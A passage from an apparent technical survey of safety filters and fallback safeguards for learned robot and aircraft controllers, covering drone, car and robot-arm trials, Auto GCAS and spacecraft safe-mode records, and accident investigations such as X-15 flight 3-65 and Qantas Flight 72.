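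A safety pilot makes the flights possible but makes it harder to judge how well the automatic safeguard works. When the pilot takes over, it is unclear whether the safeguard would have acted in time. In one Guardrails test, the pilot took control after about 140 seconds and ended the experiment, so what would have followed is unknown. When the pilot does not take over, the safeguard may have worked, the learned controller may have flown well, or the pilot may have missed a danger that never developed. Useful flight reports would list every takeover and automatic intervention with its cause, along with the hours flown under the learned controller. Those hours would also have to include enough real emergencies to test the safeguard.

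## Trials on ground robots, drones and humanoids

Model cars and small drones cost far less to crash than fighter jets, so researchers can test safeguards on them more aggressively. They can also repeat a task with the safeguard switched off, although several of the trials below lack this comparison.

### A racing drone at a geofence

The blended filter flew on quadrotors before it flew on the X-62A. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran it on a 10-gram microcontroller that checked a human pilot's commands 400 times a second. The drone had to stay inside an invisible box. Its backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover, and move away from the boundary if it was too close. Without this retreat, the drone could get stuck at the edge, where the backup has almost full control.

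In the fastest test, the pilot flew the drone towards a vertical boundary at 104 km/h and kept pushing forward. It started braking 15 metres from the boundary and stopped 1.7 metres short, which requires an average deceleration of about 3.2 g.

In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h before the filter brought it to a hover 1.8 metres above the ground. Cutting a drone's motors does not make it safe, so the filter has to add power, and it seems to have done so early. In a simulation of the test that left out air drag, the drone's top speed was 70 km/h. A falling object reaches that speed after 19 metres without drag, so the filter in the simulation must have started adding thrust at least 50 metres above the ground.

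In four more flights, the pilot approached a boundary two to four times per flight, and the drone never crossed it. The paper mentions many other flights without giving a total, and it reports none with the filter off. It describes no separate tracking system, so the 1.7 metres probably came from the same satellite and inertial unit that supplied the filter. An error in that unit would have affected both the braking and the measurement.

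### Drones that adapt a small part of a network

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, tested a learning restriction similar to adapting only the last layer. They trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind speeds. In flight, the network stayed fixed and the drone adjusted only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs into an estimate of the wind's force. The update rule also included a term that works like leakage.

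In each wind condition, the drone flew six laps of a figure-of-eight in a wind tunnel, which took about 38 seconds. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres. INDI is an adaptive method that estimates the disturbing force directly, without a learned network.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
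| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every condition, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 56% in still air to 12% in the strongest wind. The training data included winds only up to 6.1 m/s, so the fixed features may represent stronger winds less well.

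The drone also flew through gates with about 12 centimetres of clearance on each side, in winds averaging 3.1 m/s. In a 12.1 m/s wind, its mean error was 8.7 centimetres, which would have taken up most of that clearance. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to 4.9 m/s, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice that in a similar wind in the tunnel.

These flights measured accuracy, not safety violations. O'Connell and colleagues argue that adapting the whole network would be too slow for an onboard computer and could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone, but they did not fly such a version for comparison. The results show that a drone can adapt well under a tight learning restriction, but not that the restriction prevented any crashes.

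Two 2026 papers apply similar limits to other changes. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, a quadrotor carrying 35% extra mass adapted 100 parameters, about 1% of its network. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* describes tests on a palm-sized drone in changing wind, close to a surface, and with a payload of 20% of its mass. The method reduced tracking error by up to 10% compared with the closest competitor and up to 34% compared with another. For the real flights, the researchers chose a small learning rate because noisy measurements could otherwise cause aggressive updates. The small rate also made the versions of their method perform more alike than in simulation, so it probably reduced the benefit of learning.

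In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), researchers clipped a drone's propeller tips, added 60 grams, or did both. The existing controller made large tracking errors immediately after each change, before learning could help. Until the controller adapts, an output constraint has to keep the drone safe using a model that the change has made inaccurate. The learning ran on a separate workstation, so a slow update could not delay the flight commands.

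*RAPTOR* (2025) describes a recurrent network that adapted to ten quadrotor platforms without retraining. The network adapts using information it carries from one time step to the next, so limits on weight updates would not restrict the adaptation, just as they would not restrict skills stored in a robot's memory.

### A car whose filter adapts too

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, tested a system called SafeDPA on a one-tenth-scale car. The car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and in some runs it dragged a box or a chair that had not been part of its training. A network used the car's recent motion to estimate how its handling had changed. Both the learned controller and the barrier-function filter used this estimate, so an error in it could cause errors in both.

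Xiao and colleagues trained the system in simulation and then fine-tuned its model on a small amount of data from the real car driving in circles. They compared it with a version without fine-tuning and with RMA-P, an adaptive controller that had no filter but was trained with collision penalties.

| System | Safety rate: box, chair, car alone | Success rate: box, chair, car alone |
|---|---|---|
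| SafeDPA | 90%, 100%, 75% | 100%, 80%, 100% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 70%, 45%, 34% | 80%, 100%, 100% |
| RMA-P, no filter | 50%, 25%, 25% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The average safety rates are 88%, 50% and 33%. SafeDPA's rate is about 2.65 times RMA-P's, an increase of 165% rather than the 300% stated in the abstract. The paper does not give the number of trials, so the uncertainty in these rates is unknown.

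Fine-tuning made a large difference even though both versions of SafeDPA had the same type of filter, which suggests that the accuracy of the learned model limited how well the filter worked. The paper's theorem guarantees safety if the filter's margin is larger than the combined effect of the model's errors, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact bounds on these errors are hard to obtain. If the filter worked as designed, the remaining violations mean that its margin was too small for the real errors.

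The comparison with RMA-P does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the learned controllers also differed. A trial of SafeDPA with its filter switched off would have isolated it. It is also unclear why SafeDPA was least safe when the car dragged nothing, the condition in which the team had collected the fine-tuning data.

### Filters on robot arms near people

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of a Franka robot arm on three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area, taking blocks from a person's hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. All the controllers except SmolVLA were diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. SmolVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.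 It was used only for taking blocks from a person's hand because it struggled with the other two tasks.

The team's filter, PACS, calculates which space the arm and the person could each occupy while the arm comes to a stop. If these spaces could overlap while the arm's energy is above a set limit, the filter slows or stops the arm along its planned path. The sorting task allowed no contact with a moving arm. The energy limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.001 joules for the fork near the face.

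Each result below comes from 30 attempts.

| Task and controller | Success, filter off → on | Share of time in violation, filter off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% → 80% | 67% → 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% → 97% | 32% → 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% → 80% | 41% → 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% → 63% | 85% → 0% |

The filter removed every recorded violation with almost no loss of task performance. A violation here means that the safety model could not rule out a contact above the energy limit, not that someone was injured. The filter uses the same criterion to decide when to slow the arm, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that it worked as designed and does not test whether the model's assumptions about how people move are correct. In the feeding trials, a printed face with a hole for the mouth stood in for a person, and a real person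 took part only in a demonstration.

Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier-function filter on the sorting task, and the arm succeeded in only 43% of attempts, compared with 80% with PACS. The barrier filter pushed the arm off its path into positions absent from the training demonstrations, and the learned controller often failed to recover. Its reaction to being moved accounted for most of the performance lost to filtering in these trials. PACS changes only the speed, which the controllers did not receive as an input, so their inputs stayed similar to the training data when the arm slowed.

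Simulation studies with VLA models point to the same problem. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concludes that a filter should guide the robot back to its task as well as away from obstacles. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the safety constraint while the model generates its movements. The robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of cases and completed 81.62% of tasks. This was better than with a filter that corrected single actions, but the robot still collided in about one case in six.

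PACS is hard to extend to stationary objects. The arm can wait for a person's hand because the hand will usually move away, but if a vase stands in the planned path, the arm will wait until somebody changes the plan.

### When the danger depends on what an object is

A geofence is a set of coordinates, so engineers can calculate a drone's margin from its position and speed. A robot arm in a kitchen has no such fixed boundary, because the safe margin depends on the objects involved. The arm can safely move an empty mug over a laptop but not a full one, and it must keep a knife farther from a hand than a sponge. The filter's margin is therefore a function *h*(*x*, *o*) of the robot's state *x* and a description *o* of the objects, which a second learned system usually has to provide.

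The filter's proof does not cover this second system. If the system fails to recognise a hazard in 1% of the tasks that include one, a robot that meets 200 such tasks a day will be unprotected in two of them.

Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. Wang and colleagues warn that learned scene models may miss rare or hidden objects.

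*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters for VLA models that enforce geometric limits or rules about what objects mean, and proposes one guided by the model's own attention, its internal weighting of inputs. This could make the filter simpler, but if the model gives a hazard little attention, the filter may miss it too.

PACS avoided most of this difficulty because its guarantee assumes the person's position is known to within a fixed error, and the researchers set the energy limit for each task in advance. A household robot would have to recognise by itself whether it was near a hand, an eye or a cushion.

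### Detecting that a robot arm is about to fail

A failure detector looks for signs that the VLA model is failing, such as inconsistent movements or unusual internal signals, so it does not need a description of every hazard. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores based on such signs and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The paper tests this detector on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per controller. The competing detectors were too slow to run live, so the paper tests them only on recordings.

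Recordings show whether an alarm came but not whether stopping the robot would have helped. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also relies on recordings, with 320 failed and 80 successful attempts from simulated and real robots. For each task, the researchers set the alarm threshold from 19 successful attempts, aiming for false alarms in 5% of successful ones. With 19 attempts, conformal prediction puts the threshold at the highest of their scores. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 19, and about one set in seven would give a true false-alarm rate above 10%. Calibrating on successes also gives no guarantee about how many failures the detector catches.

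The guarantee in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), like other conformal guarantees, holds only if new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that VLA models remain sensitive to changed conditions, so a threshold set in the laboratory may fail in a home. The study tests whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust.

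The robot also has to identify the type of failure, because a slipping cup and a jammed gripper need different responses. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector on a real robot correctly classified 54% to 57% of failures on tasks from its training and 13% to 22% on new tasks, where guessing would give 20%. On an unfamiliar task, the robot therefore needs a response that is safe for every type of failure.

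### Balancing robots have no simple off switch

Stopping is a suitable response to any failure for most robot arms. When the power goes off, brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance even to stand, so it can still tip over with its joints locked.

An emergency stop that cuts the power to a standing robot could make it fall and injure the person the stop was meant to protect. When a stiff body 1.7 metres tall tips over from standing, its head hits the ground at about √(3*gL*) = 7 m/s, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the height. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the fall releases about 530 joules, 2,000 times the limit for a free hand in the handover trials.

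In a controlled descent, the robot squats or kneels before it switches off. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 metres would reduce the remaining energy to about 235 joules. If a fall is inevitable, the robot can still control how it lands. Japanese researchers reported in 2003 that HRP-2P, a human-sized humanoid, could fall in a controlled way and stand up again. But such falling motions are mainly designed to limit damage to the robot, which may still land on someone nearby, such as a child.

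Another response is to take a step. In the simplest model of balance, a robot moving at speed *v* with its centre of mass at height *z* can come to rest if it puts its foot at a distance

*v*√(*z*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass. Researchers call this place the capture point. After a push that moves the robot at 0.5 m/s, it is 15 centimetres ahead. The robot keeps tipping while it moves its leg, so if the step takes 0.3 seconds, the foot has to land about 41 centimetres from where the robot was standing. The response needs a free patch of floor, a working leg and a good estimate of the robot's motion. The fault that triggered the emergency may have removed any of these.

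The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still a working draft, so its requirements could change and manufacturers could not yet certify robots to it. Until these robots can reliably lower themselves to the ground despite a fault, the most dependable protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can step and fall.

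### What laboratory trials leave out

These trials mostly took place in uncluttered spaces. The SafeDPA car had one obstacle, in the same place as in its simulator, and a motion-capture system tracked the car's position. The PACS trials involved one person at a time. In a crowd, the spaces people could reach would cover most of the area around the arm, and a filter that stops the arm for each person might hardly let it move.

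The trials were also too short to show the effects of wear. Unlike the sudden damage from clipping a propeller, the slow deterioration of bearings, brakes and batteries can use up a filter's margin without causing an error large enough to trip a monitor. On the racing drone, for example, the thrust from a given throttle command depended on the battery voltage, and the altitude controller had to correct for the change.

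Rare objects are the hardest to include in trials. If a dangerous object appears in one task out of 1,000, a series of 30 attempts has a 3% chance of including it. Researchers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, but Zhou and colleagues point out that resetting a real robot is expensive and that some failures are irreversible. Researchers can deliberately place known hazards in front of the robot, but, as in simulation, they can't include hazards they haven't foreseen.

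## Records from systems in service

Safeguards that have been in service for years have faced some of the rare dangers that most laboratory trials are too short to include. Two have public records: the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on F-16 and F-35 fighters, and safe mode on spacecraft. Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot, and safe mode responds mainly to faults in conventional hardware and software. Their records can therefore show how such safeguards perform against familiar dangers, but not how often a neural network would need them.

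### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex filter with a simulated backup. Its only recovery manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts collisions from precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. In effect, it keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and starts the manoeuvre when that path is about to meet the ground.

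Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, about 490 knots. If it keeps its speed and pulls *n* g, the height it loses while levelling out from a dive angle *γ* is

(*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)].

A 5 g pull loses about 450 metres of height. If the aircraft takes one second to roll upright first, it loses another 177 metres, so the recovery needs roughly 630 metres. At 1,000 metres above flat ground, the system can therefore wait 2.1 seconds before starting the recovery. If the aircraft is upside down and the roll takes two seconds, the system can wait only 1.1 seconds. A real system also needs a buffer for errors in the map, the position and the aircraft model.

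The system waits this long because of how its designers ranked its requirements. It must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter units, defines the second requirement as activating only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and an early pull-up would spoil an attack or a training exercise. Pilots can also override the system, and needless pull-ups would give them a reason to do so.

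The order makes sense when the supervised controller is usually right. A trained pilot recovers from nearly every dive, so the system can wait until almost no time is left before intervening. An unverified network has not been shown to be that reliable, so its designers might accept more nuisance activations in return for a larger buffer.

### The count of saves

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Before that, a test team flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about eleven an hour, so the tests were good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but not of how often the system would act in ordinary flying.

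The published counts of saves differ, probably because they date from different years:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), latest save July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL, undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin, undated | 12 | 13 |

The first two counts come from AFRL, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The second of these is in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The highest count comes from the manufacturer, on a page that still describes the F-35 installation of June 2019 as a plan. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026, but gives no new total.

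All 12 saves that Lockheed Martin reports involved F-16s. For the F-35, the company cites only the programme office's forecast that Auto GCAS will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life.

None of these counts comes with flight hours or nuisance activations. Lockheed Martin says that more than 600 F-16s carry the system. If all of them had carried it from the start and flown 250 hours a year (an assumed figure), the fleet would have flown about 875,000 hours by July 2020, with one save in roughly every 87,000 hours. One nuisance activation in 1,000 hours would then mean 87 needless pull-ups for each save, and one in 100,000 hours would mean fewer than one. The published record is compatible with either rate, although pilots would experience the two very differently.

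AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. There are too few saves to support that figure on their own. Even if the system had never failed in 12 real emergencies, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it works in at least 78% of such emergencies. Showing 98% with the same confidence would require about 149 emergencies without a failure, which would take almost 90 years to occur at the rate of the first ten saves. The 98% presumably comes from analysing past accidents or from simulation.

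### The crashes it did not prevent

Many fighter losses have causes that Auto GCAS does not address. In December 2025, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, crashed in California after compressor blades broke in its engine. The pilot ejected about four minutes after losing thrust, according to *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (Military Times, 2026). Auto GCAS rolls an aircraft level and pulls it up, which cannot save one without a working engine. Nor does it prevent mid-air collisions, which according to AFRL had destroyed about one Air Force F-16 a year on average.

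Some aircraft do not have Auto-GCAS, including an F-16V that Taiwan lost on a night flight in January 2026 after the pilot reported that a computer fault had hidden his flight path and altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which make the installation difficult, and that the work may last until 2028. Auto-GCAS addresses dangers such as disorientation at night, but it is unclear whether it would have worked with that computer out of action.

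Crashes into the ground by aircraft fitted with Auto GCAS would be the most informative cases. An AFRL specialist says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions on the main F-16 models that carry it, but AFRL does not list failures alongside the saves. Without that list, nobody outside the programme can calculate the share of emergencies in which the system worked.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

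A prevented accident leaves no wreck to count. Suppose a safeguard acts *N* times, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the *i*-th case would have ended in an accident without it. The expected number of accidents prevented is then

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N,

minus any accidents the safeguard causes. Engineers can record *N* directly, but they have to estimate each *p*ᵢ.

For Auto GCAS, each *p*ᵢ is probably close to 1, because the system acts only when hardly any other recovery is possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best-documented save, over Arizona in May 2016, in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor ordered him by radio to recover, first at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000 feet, but got no response. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft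 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

Even in this case, Lockheed Martin says the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself, so he might have woken in time without the system. But he would have had to understand the situation, roll the aircraft and pull up within those few seconds. Estimates of 0.95 and 0.99 for *p*ᵢ are equally defensible, and the difference hardly affects the total.

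AFRL calls the July 2020 event a "confirmed" save but does not give its criterion. A reasonable criterion would be that the aircraft, continuing on its recorded flight path without the automatic pull-up, would have hit the ground before a pilot could react.

Accident rates provide a separate check on the number of saves. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, so one such collision a year implies about four losses a year in all. It attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, or about two a year. At that rate, we would expect about 12 ground collisions across the whole US fleet from September 2014 to July 2020, compared with ten aircraft saved on the models that carried the system. Weber attributes only 26% of aircraft losses to ground collisions, which would give about six, but that figure may cover other aircraft too. The check is crude, since the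 historical averages may not fit those years, but it suggests that the number of saves is plausible.

Prevented accidents are much harder to count when a safeguard acts early. If a filter on delivery robots intervenes 1,000 times and 2% of those cases would have ended in a collision, it has prevented 20 collisions. If the share is 0.5%, it has prevented five, and the logs would look the same. The problem is worse when a learned controller has come to depend on its filter, because it will cause many interventions. Counting each one as a prevented accident would credit the filter with correcting behaviour that training with it had encouraged.

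### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Imken and colleagues compiled the main collection of safe-mode data in 2018. It covers 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted statistical curves to the times between entries and to the recovery times. On average, entries were 245 days apart and recovery took about 56 hours.

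A five-year cruise lasts 1,826 days, so it should include about 7.5 entries (1,826/245). According to the fitted curve, about 95% of such cruises would have between 2 and 14.

At 56 hours each, 7.5 recoveries take 17.5 days. But operators may not notice immediately that a spacecraft is in safe mode. In their simulations, Pujari and colleagues assume that radio contact occurs every three days and that restoring normal work takes 12 hours after the recovery. If entries happen at random moments, the average wait for contact is about 36 hours, so each entry interrupts normal work for about 104 hours. The total is then about 32 days, or 1.8% of the cruise.

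Mission planners need a bad case as well as an average. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission a million times. With the curves above, 99.7% of the simulated missions had no more than 19 entries and about 82 days of lost time. A second model, which accounted for mission type, gave a lower limit of 11 entries but a slightly higher one of 85 days, because it predicted longer recoveries. The two estimates are much closer for lost time than for entries, but both models were fitted to the same data and could share its errors.

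The lost days matter most on spacecraft with electric engines, which push weakly for months at a time. A spacecraft that stops thrusting for a week drifts off its planned path and may need extra propellant or arrive late. Trajectory designers therefore use the safe-mode data to plan for interruptions. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses the fitted curves to set how many interruptions a trajectory must survive, and *MASTO* (2026) still cites the 2018 study.

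*A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) also examines whether the risk changes over time. In the simpler of two fitted curves, the daily chance of another safing event falls as time passes since the last one, and is about 26% lower after 100 days than after 10. This could mean that operators fix problems after each event, or it could come from pooling different spacecraft, because the long gaps belong mostly to the reliable ones. The more complex curve shows no such fall, and the paper leaves the question open.

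The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown. "Operations" includes mistakes by people on Earth. A bad decision by a learned controller would presumably count as software, along with ordinary programming errors, so no one could tell from the present categories whether learned controllers were causing more entries.

### Weaknesses in the safe-mode data

The 245-day average leaves out the time between a spacecraft's last safe-mode entry and the end of its record. If a spacecraft enters safe mode after one year and then flies for four more without entering it again, the analysis counts the first year and ignores the other four. This makes entries look more frequent than they are.

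A rough check suggests that the overall error is small. The 2019 study gives each mission's length in five-year bands. If we take the middle of each band, and somewhat less than a year for each of the four missions with data only from their flight to Mars, the spacecraft flew for about 156 years in total. The 240 entries therefore average one about every 237 days. The bands allow anything from 170 to 300 days, but the estimate includes the quiet periods.

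An average also hides differences between missions. One Mars mission without electric engines averaged 186 days between entries and 76 hours per recovery, while a mission with electric engines averaged 276 days between entries. Pujari and colleagues withhold the missions' names. Nearly every mission also has at least one entry with incomplete recovery times, and the analysis assumes that one entry does not lead to another.

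Most importantly, the 56-hour average recovery time covers only spacecraft that recovered. Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe launched in February 2025, lost contact a day later and never recovered, so its failure would not raise the average. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that software pointed the probe's solar panels away from the Sun, and that a review panel also blamed "many erroneous on-board fault management actions". Safing can therefore contribute to a loss, as it did on the Japanese satellite Hitomi. NASA released the panel's report only in response to a freedom-of-information request. If agencies announce recoveries but withhold some failure reports, the public record of safing will be too favourable.

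### Safe-mode entries in 2025 and 2026

The Jupiter orbiter Juno entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to the planet. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported its return to normal operations on 10 April 2025.

On 30 October 2026, the Mars rover Perseverance entered safe mode because of a radio problem. The radio normally sends regular pings, which the main computer uses as a heartbeat signal. According to Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue*, the computer switched to the backup radio after 25 pings were missing, which took about 100 seconds. The rover could wait that long because it was standing on solid ground.

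The rover's operators brought it out of safe mode, but then found that the backup radio was transmitting at about half its expected power. Scientific work was still on hold when NASA (2026) published a notice about the problem on 19 November, almost three weeks after the fault. A record of only the time in safe mode would leave out most of this delay.

Mars Odyssey, which has orbited Mars since 2001, also entered safe mode in November 2026, after one of the reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft stopped. Odyssey needs three of its four wheels and had already lost one in 2012, so it has no spare left. It can use its thrusters instead, but that would consume propellant and shorten its life.

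These safe-mode entries do not count as prevented accidents the way the F-16 saves do. Without safe mode, Odyssey might have turned its solar panels or antenna the wrong way, and the rover might only have failed to send its data, so *p*ᵢ is unknown in both cases. The spacecraft data therefore measure how often safe mode acts and how much it disrupts missions, but not how many spacecraft it has saved.

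### What carries over to learned controllers

The recovery part of Auto GCAS carries over best to learned controllers. Once the system has taken control, it uses the same terrain map, prediction and 5 g pull whether a pilot or a neural network put the aircraft into the dive. The saves are therefore evidence that a simple backup can take over from a failing controller and recover a fast machine, provided the aircraft still works and the danger is on the map.

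The rate of emergencies with human pilots does not predict the rate with learned controllers, because the causes differ. Pilots sometimes faint, for example, while a network may misread a camera image because of a few unusual pixels. Pilots also make most of their mistakes one at a time, whereas a whole fleet may run the same network. A faulty update could put many aircraft into the same wrong manoeuvre on the same day, and a record of one or two saves a year is no evidence of how the safeguard would cope with that.

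Both records also concern dangers that engineers already understood well. Auto GCAS keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, which does not move, and Lockheed Martin traces the system to nearly three decades of research. Spacecraft engineers know that wheels stop and radios fail. Neither record covers dangers that can be detected only by recognising what an object is, and a household robot faces many of these.

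Safe mode also has the advantage that a spacecraft can usually wait for days while experts investigate, unlike a car in a motorway lane or an aircraft in flight.

No comparable public record seems to exist for a learned controller in service. Such a record would have to list the operating hours, every intervention and its cause, the nuisance activations, and the accidents that happened despite the safeguard. The closest equivalent may be the reports that California has required from companies testing self-driving cars, which give the miles driven and the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. These cars use learned components, but on many of those occasions a test driver took over as a precaution, and the reports do not show how often an automatic filter changed a command while the car stayed in autonomous mode.

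## Accident investigations

The records of Auto GCAS and spacecraft safe mode consist mostly of successes, but some accident reports describe safeguards that caused the harm themselves. A safeguard's monitor may misclassify the situation, or its response may not do what the designers intended. A safeguard can also work as designed and put the machine in its designated safe state when that state is unsafe in the circumstances. Each failure needs a different repair.

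Government agencies investigated the X-15, Qantas and Hitomi accidents described below. Cruise hired the firms that examined its collision. The fullest accounts of the Waymo stoppages are filings by the company and by the city of San Francisco, which emphasise different things.

### X-15 flight 3-65

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. One of the three built had a control system that adjusted its own gains during flight, the factors that determine how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. This self-adjustment raises some of the same questions as a controller that learns in operation, although the system had no neural network or training data.

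A control surface turns an aircraft much more strongly in dense air than in thin air, so the gain has to fall as the aircraft descends. The system kept the gain close to the point at which the control loop starts to oscillate, instead of calculating it from the altitude. A component called the gain changer was supposed to lower the gain when the oscillation grew.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this X-15. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists a computer malfunction light after engine shutdown, then a "damper tripout and reset", meaning the automatic stabilisation disconnected and came back on. Adams then reported a spin. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

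According to *The Loss of Maj. Michael Adams in X-15A-3*, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet and went into an upside-down dive, from which Adams had a good chance of recovering. But the control system began to oscillate just as the spin ended, and the oscillation prevented the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke up, and Adams died.

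At the reported rate of descent, the fall from 118,000 to 65,000 feet took about 20 seconds. In a standard atmosphere, the pressure of the oncoming air would have risen roughly eightfold in that time, so the gain should have fallen to about an eighth. This is the opposite of parameter drift, because the gain stayed too high when it needed to fall quickly, so freezing it would not have helped. A better restriction would have been to cap the gain and lower the cap as the measured air pressure rose, because the cap would not have depended on the gain changer.

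The aircraft was already out of control at 230,000 feet, so the adaptive control system's gain did not start the accident. The system later took away a chance to recover. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a much later NASA review, calls the crash the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

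### Qantas Flight 72

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if its angle of attack becomes too large. The flight computers of the Airbus A330 prevent this by pushing the nose down, even against the pilot's command. This envelope protection is an output constraint in software with no learned parts.

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that measure its airspeed, attitude and angle of attack began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

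An ATSB interim report had already established that the other two units worked correctly throughout, so this was not a common-cause sensor failure. The computers had enough good data to reject the spikes, and normally did. When one unit's angle of attack jumped, they ignored it and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when the hold ended, they could accept it as real. The final report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, describes the algorithm as "generally very effective" but unable to handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart.

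Pushing the nose down is the right response to a real stall, so the fault was in the monitoring. Holding the old value for longer would have closed this gap but also delayed the protection in a real stall. Using the middle value of the three units would have rejected any spike from a single unit, whatever its timing.

According to Australian Aviation, Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although the investigators never found what triggered the spikes. Airbus could fix the algorithm without knowing the trigger because a safeguard has to tolerate false data from one unit whatever the cause.

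### Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi, which used conventional control software, broke up in March 2016, five weeks after launch. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency published its findings and planned reforms that June in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

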